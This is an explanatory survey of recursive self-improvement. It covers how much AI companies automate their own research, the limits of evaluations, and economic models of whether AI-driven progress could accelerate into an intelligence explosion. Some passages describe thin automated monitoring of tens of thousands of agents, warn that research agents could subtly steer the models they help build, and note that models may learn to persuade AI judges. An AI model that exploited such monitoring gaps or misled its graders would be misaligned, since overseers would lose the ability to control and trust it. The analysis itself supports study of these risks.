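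A test can also show improvement where there is none. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that both score zero, one of which is easier to improve. Any improver gains 0.1 on the harder program and 0.8 on the easier one. If an early improver gets the harder program and a later one gets the easier program, the later one will seem far better even though the two are equal. A swap test must therefore start from identical programs, because programs with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve.

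Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call an ignition test, on AIDE². They had two agents try to improve the research agent from step 47. One was the step-47 agent itself, and the other was the human-built agent that had written the original rewrites. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion from either difference.

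A clear answer would require many long runs. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the evolved agent is better by 0.01, researchers would need about 16 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main run took eight days for 99 rewrites, so a 50-step run would take about four days. Doing all 32 runs one after another would take about four months.

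Cost doesn't explain everything, because many studies ran a comparison that tests something else. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the new method won in 22 of those. Seven compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper also does. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same program, because the two runs soon have different programs to work on. Nine make some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator. Three use the same starting point but don't state that the budgets were equal.

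Only four comparisons gave both improvers the same starting point and equal budgets, and the later improver did better in three of them. In MetaRSI, the original improver raised one copy of a system by 4.9 points, while an updated improver raised an identical copy by 7.2. Sivia also did better with its learned improver than with its initial one. The third is the Berkeley and Sakana AI loop, whose incomplete test the previous section described. In the fourth, STOP, the later improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey of the field, Wu, Xu and colleagues likewise find that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that nobody has demonstrated reliably accelerating improvement.

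The census covers only papers that use the phrase and records only what they report, so it may miss tests that went unreported. It probably also makes the studies look more careful than they are. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, without knowing which answers were whose, sided with the person in 174 cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement had tested it on tasks not used in selection, and 14% had audited two or more reruns. In the full census, most of which no person checked study by study, the shares are 60% and 22%.

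## How much of AI development AI now does

In the loops described so far, people chose the tasks and defined the scores. To build its own successor, an AI system would also have to choose the tasks and decide which results matter. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes with spreadsheets. The work falls into roughly six stages, and AI does much more of some than of others.

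| Stage | In the spreadsheet project | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Decide that spreadsheets matter more than, say, translation | People |
| Forming ideas | Suggest training the model to repair broken spreadsheets | People, with suggestions from AI |
| Coding | Write a program that breaks spreadsheets and scores the repairs | Mostly AI, while people direct and review |
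| Running experiments | Train a small model on the new data and restart it after a crash | AI and people |
| Reading results | Find out why scores rose on budgets but fell on timetables | AI and people |
| Deciding what to trust | Decide whether the gain is real and the data should go into the full-size model | People |

Most of the evidence for the right-hand column comes from AI companies, which benefit from showing that their models are useful. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, companies often use new models for their own research before they release them.

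### Writing code

Coding has changed the most. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, up from a few percent before February 2025. People wrote only part of the rest, which also includes automatically generated files and lines whose origin is missing from the company's records.

The share of lines that AI writes doesn't show how much of the work it does, though. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer went from merging 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the engineer would still be writing 160 lines a day, more than they used to merge. The percentage alone doesn't show that people write less code, although one employee said they had written none for about five months. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost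 certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

Claude also needs less correction than before. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, which took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. But another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the model it judges.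 The rate can also change when engineers give Claude different work.

Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, employees using its best internal model put the gain at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR gave these later answers very little weight, because the polls were informal, staff put little effort into answering, and one person's gain is not the whole company's. METR had already said in May that its earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

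### Running experiments

As a test, Anthropic has each new model speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again, and every version must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

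Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting program can be improved, and that real training runs would not speed up this much. The human figure is what a person achieves in a working day, not the most a person could achieve, so the result doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better. The comparison between models is more informative because they all took the same test.

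Gains are much smaller on code that engineers have already tuned. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests changed versions of programs and builds on the best. Google's Gemini models propose the changes. DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to an already tuned kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

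Together these figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve is still a case of AI improving its own training, since Gemini models helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. But faster training does not by itself make the next model better at proposing changes, and people had chosen both the kernel and the test.

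Experiments also involve a lot of routine supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that the company's agents, working alone, succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for the systems that run finished models. A laboratory could therefore hand most of its monitoring to agents but would still need people to start most of its runs.

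OpenAI's agents now run for more hours than its researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that the November one updates, reports that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. However, an hour of agent running time may produce much less than an hour of a researcher's time, particularly when several agents try the same thing at once.

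### Choosing the next step

After an experiment, somebody has to work out what the result means and what to try next. Anthropic tested this ability on records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026:

1. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour.
2. A model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step.
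3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where researchers had chosen poorly, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were poor.

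Anthropic used the second set to check whether the judge was biased, and the low win rate suggests that it doesn't automatically prefer a Claude model's answer. But hindsight could explain both results. The judge could see that the researcher's step had led nowhere in the first set and had worked in the second, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion in either. The rise from 51% to 64% is more convincing than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments. Even so, newer models may have become better at persuading the judge, as happened in Zhou's experiment with self-graded mathematics.

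### Whole research projects

Anthropic has also let Claude-based agents run a project from start to finish. They had to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, a question that matters because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

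A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model scored 80, a method that reached 70 would close half of the gap. In the experiment, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

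Two people working 40-hour weeks would have had about a tenth of those hours, so the comparison is uneven. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

Anthropic calls this project open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead groups it with AlphaEvolve and AIDE², because the project's agents could check each idea against an automatic score. The paper's own experiment gave agents no such score.

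They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so no model could have learned the answers in training or looked them up. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that analyses tables has changed in character.

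Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics chips and full web access. One author from each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference submission. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for logistics such as a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also close to the original authors' ideas.

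The agents made mistakes in deciding which ideas deserved more work. The agent studying personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours and ignored the others. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

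Criticism didn't solve the agents' problems. Each could send drafts to another AI agent acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance. The referee identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them alongside a lot of minor ones. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they needed a different approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool.

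An AI referee that could reliably identify good research would be valuable, because developers could use its verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. This experiment can't show whether such a referee exists. Both papers were poor, so the referee may have rejected them for their faults, or it may reject everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. No person attempted the task in six days, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the deadline. But both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, so a shortage of resources probably doesn't explain the failure. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same problems appeared.

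Earlier tests had seemed more favourable to AI. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues regard acceptance as weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

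The agents did well on supervising stronger models, where each attempt produced a number, but badly on the two unpublished questions, where they had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. The 97% result and the two rejections therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### Measuring the whole process

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover every stage of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

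Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

The share of work that AI leads can also rise because AI takes on new work. Suppose AI leads 1 of a company's 100 tasks. If agents then take on 34 extra tasks that nobody had time for, AI leads 35 of 134, or 26%, while people still do everything they did before. Claude does take on work that staff would otherwise have skipped, so this may explain some of the increase, depending on how the index weights different tasks.

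OpenAI uses a milestone instead. In its September report, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no minimum success rate. On tasks of only four to eight hours, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months.

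OpenAI estimates that the agents improved quickly between March and October but still failed more than half of tasks lasting two to eight hours when working without help. Their success rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement, using tasks such as finding faults in research systems, improving kernels and training methods, and running machine learning experiments. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score doesn't show what share of the tasks a model passed, let alone how close it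 is to full recursive self-improvement.

When OpenAI released Sol in July, it said the model had helped with the later training of Luna, a smaller model, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders can't tell which decisions Sol made.

### What people still decide

No publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, according to Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October paper from the research organisation RAND. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI proposed. That figure would be a better indicator of recursive self-improvement than the share of code AI writes, but neither Anthropic's index nor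 OpenAI's success rates provide it.

Companies could have more capable systems that they haven't disclosed. The best check on this so far is METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered unreleased models. Infobae reports that staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express. It also concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

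According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But its finding covers a single company, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public.

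At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of the text its agents produced. This is limited evidence that agents do little of the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. "Train the model on broken spreadsheets" is one sentence, but the code to do it could run to thousands of lines. Even if an agent chose every project at a laboratory, nearly all the text it produced might still be code.

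People disagree about how much this remaining human part matters. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. On this view, people who mostly set directions can each steer far more work than before, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is raising a score that someone has already defined. If most of it is raising scores, the two rejected papers provide little evidence about how soon AI could build its successor.

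The human share of the work is shrinking fastest in coding and running experiments. There is less evidence of a trend in choosing goals. Nearly all the figures that track change over time come from the AI companies, while Kirgis and colleagues tested the agents at only one point in time. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results would show whether research judgement is improving as quickly as engineering.

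People are also letting automated systems make some of the decisions about what to trust. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that automated checks screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

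That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. Nobody could read them all, but a human is unlikely to see anything the automated reviewers wrongly dismiss. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so somebody who gained control of one could subtly influence the models it helps build.

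## Whether automated AI research would speed up or stall

Automating more of AI research would speed it up, but progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. The gain depends partly on how much of the work still requires people, and on whether better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down.

### The work that stays with people

If machines take over a share *p* of a job and do it *s* times as fast as people did, the speed of the whole job rises by this factor:

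speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people spend ten of them testing and reviewing the results. Machines take over the other 90 hours of work and do it ten times as fast. The project then takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the machines were infinitely fast, the ten human hours would remain, so the project could never run more than ten times as fast.

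| Share of the work automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If machines do 90% of the work at ten times human speed, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Making the machines ten times faster raises that to 9.2, and so does keeping the original machines and automating nine tenths of the testing and review that people still do. Once the machines are 100 times as fast as people, automating those checks helps far more than speeding up the machines again.

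The human hours can also grow. If they rose by 20%, as review times for AI-written changes did at the company He and colleagues studied, the limit would fall from 10 to 8.3. A laboratory can raise its limit by approving more changes without comment, as that company's reviewers did, but it then knows less about whether its changes work.

The current level of automation implies a modest speedup. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. If that work had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, research as a whole would run 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

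Each halving of the human share doubles the limit. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their economic model if task automation advances fast enough.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

If machines did all the research, progress would depend on how much each improvement helped to produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures software efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, when GPT-2 was released.

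More efficient software could let the same chips do more AI research, which would then improve the software further. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then do 2.3 times as much research, which is another 1.2 doublings of effort. That effort brings 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 doublings of efficiency, and so on.

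| Round | Doublings of efficiency if r = 1.2 | Total gain | Doublings of efficiency if r = 0.7 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 times | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.44 | 6.2 times | 0.49 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 1.73 | 21 times | 0.34 | 2.9 times |

If *r* is 1.2, each round brings a larger gain than the last. If it is 1, each round doubles the software's efficiency. If it is 0.7, the gains shrink, and even infinitely many rounds would make the software only about five times as efficient. In Naam's earlier example, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, which makes *r* 0.5, so his machines never pass a fixed level.

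The table relies on several assumptions:

- Machines do all the research.
- The number of chips stays the same, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research they can do.
- *r* doesn't change from round to round.
- Neither data nor the computing power for experiments runs short.
- The totals count only the progress that follows from the first doubling of effort. Other research continues, so a low *r* means that progress slows, not that it stops.

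The length of each round matters too. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and every round takes three months. Efficiency would double 6.4 times in the first year. If efficiency now triples every year, as one estimate suggests, that is about four years of progress in one. The second year would bring more than eight years of progress. Progress would be faster than exponential, but efficiency would still be finite on any given date. If each round instead took 20% longer than the last, efficiency would double at a constant rate and progress would not accelerate.

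Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models make a mathematical singularity look easier to reach than it is. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero, as it does in Chalmers's four-year example.

### Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that they found this across a range of industries, products and firms. This pattern doesn't imply that *r* is below 1.

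Chips are a good counterexample, because their capacity kept doubling even as the next improvement got harder to find. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014, which is just over four doublings. Capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of capacity. Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips don't produce more chip designers. AI research might differ, since more efficient software could make it possible to run more AI researchers.

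The calendar time between improvements may also not show how much harder the work has become. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last but has three times as many researchers, it arrives in two thirds of the time. *From Grind to Grasp* adds that shared methods and results reduce how much work each researcher has to repeat.

Historical studies give some support to the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, past advances alone don't produce new ones fast enough to sustain progress. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion about software. Self-sustaining progress would need an additional feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

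In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If these estimates are right, fully automated AI research would accelerate unless something else ran short.

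But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and models behind such estimates are flawed, and plausible values include some below 1. For language models, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, which leaves out work in other parts of AI that later helped language models. If that work grew faster than the number of papers, the true ratio is lower.

### How strong the loop is now

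Those estimates concern a future in which machines do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three relationships:

1. **From software to capability.** When software efficiency doubles, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 4.5 points. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale.
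2. **From capability to research.** Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage. This is the hardest of the three to measure.
3. **From research to software.** Each doubling of research effort brings about one doubling of efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year.

Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining only if it would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. For that to happen, a gain of 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is about 15% for each point.

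Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

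At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.6, close to the fading example in the table above. But this number depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The first row below uses the original values, and each other row changes one.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (progress sustains itself above 1) |
|---|---|
| The values Cunningham and colleagues use | 0.6 |
| Researchers' work accounts for only a third of research effort | 0.2 |
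| *r* is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 1.1 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| AI makes researchers 12 times as productive instead of four times | 1.0 |

None of these changes is far-fetched. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that efficiency grows tenfold a year. The 12-fold gain comes from Anthropic's informal staff polls, which METR largely discounted. The polls were also about a newer model, which probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure in the last row is probably too high.

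Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. It also comes from staff describing Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain is for Opus 4.8.

The third relationship may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but efficiency isn't, each doubling of effort brings less than one doubling of efficiency, and the threshold is above 15%.

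In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess about the present, but it doesn't show how close the threshold is.

### When researchers have to share the chips

Automated AI researchers need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

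In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to measure whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say that if AI experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

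Researchers can already use very small models to predict some features of larger ones, and automated research might improve these predictions. But cheap experiments may show little about what works at the largest scale, so some ideas will still need expensive tests.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so the increase would be about a thousandfold. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, and the number of chips stays the same, research effort would rise roughly tenfold, the cube root of 1,000.

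A tenfold rise would still be very large, but it is a hundredth of the rise in the number of researchers. The one-third share would probably not hold over such a large change. Research effort would rise more than tenfold if researchers could replace most experiments with better reasoning, but it might hardly rise if every idea needed its own experiment.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one step 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency almost doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a kernel that runs at half the maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

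*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The concern is that agents make the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit, and then run out. ELITE, the coding agent that rewrote itself without task scores, followed this pattern, since its first accepted change brought most of the gain. But ELITE's underlying model stayed the same, and a better model might find harder improvements.

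### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The paper by Chan and colleagues drew attention partly because its authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

They accept that today's loop is too weak, citing Cunningham and colleagues, and say that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Their argument is about what would happen once machines did all the research. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI would be progressing ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

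Part of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. The earlier example with three-month rounds would come close to meeting the first definition within two years but would never meet the second.

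There is also disagreement about how much extra researchers would help. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their current researchers, and suggest from this that a much larger workforce could speed it up. But losing researchers and gaining them need not have equal effects. If ten cooks share one oven, losing nine would badly slow the kitchen, but adding 90 might not produce many more meals.

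Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their case lacks direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold up progress, and that they have no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate. Judging which ideas deserve more work could be one of these tasks, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at this.

Faster progress at one company doesn't settle the dispute either. METR's review found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A strengthening loop could explain this, but so could more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. To tell whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to know how fast the models would have improved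 without this growth.

Companies already hold some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest that a company randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This experiment would be expensive, but it would show more directly than past trends whether labour can substitute for computing power.

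### Chips, power and time

A laboratory can put better software to work almost immediately, but new chips and data centres take years. Chan and colleagues therefore expect any early explosion to come from software. It would have to happen largely on the chips that companies already had.

Old hardware might then hold back new software. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in training methods bring larger gains at large scale. They estimated that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a deliberately extreme model:

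capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power) × computing power

If algorithm quality and computing power both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing, because computing power is still 10. Doubling computing power to 20 then raises capability to 400. In this model, automated researchers could find excellent methods but have to wait years for the chips that would make them useful.

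Another possible explanation for Gundlach's result is that researchers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that suit large models. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for methods that work well on the chips they had.

More chips also need electricity, money and places to put them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better AI can raise companies' revenue, which they can then spend on more computing power. Davidson and colleagues include this economic loop in their model. In one simulation, they fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Ord's objection applies to such results if the model lets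 each cycle become arbitrarily short.

Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more, no matter how quickly a machine designs the next model. A company could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently. Nobody knows how much either approach could help.

Peter Bentley argues that full self-improvement also needs new hardware and real-world tests. Better software may reduce the need for new hardware, so hardware may not be an early obstacle. Real-world tests are harder to avoid outside software. A coding agent can test a change in minutes, but a new drug has to be tested in patients, and a faster computer can't make a clinical trial much shorter.

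Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than for the broad range of skills the economy uses. AI research could then speed up sharply while medicine and manufacturing advanced at close to their old pace. This acceleration would stall if improving AI required skills in which AI was progressing more slowly, or real-world evidence that only those skills could supply.

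## How far off the singularity is

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from early 2027 to 2116. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, though they also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### What forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two milestones: an automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later forecast from the same group, places a superhuman AI researcher between them. The right-hand column below is an inference from what AI systems still do badly.

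| Event | What it means | What must happen before the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI must also judge which research ideas deserve work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | AI must master fields where feedback is slower, such as law or management |
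| Top-expert AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Each generation must help enough in producing the next |
| Superintelligence | AI does almost everything better than people | AI must speed up work outside the laboratory, including experiments and factories |
| Singularity | Progress becomes too fast for people to predict | – |

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good engineers but chose badly between ideas, so the step from coder to researcher may be large. There is some evidence that it is smaller. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement. But the tasks used had answers that a program could check, and AI already does best on tasks of that kind.

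The later steps could also take years, so someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 may have the same overall forecast as someone who expects the singularity in 2045. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people forecast, such as AI's first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### How the early dates have fared

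Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did.

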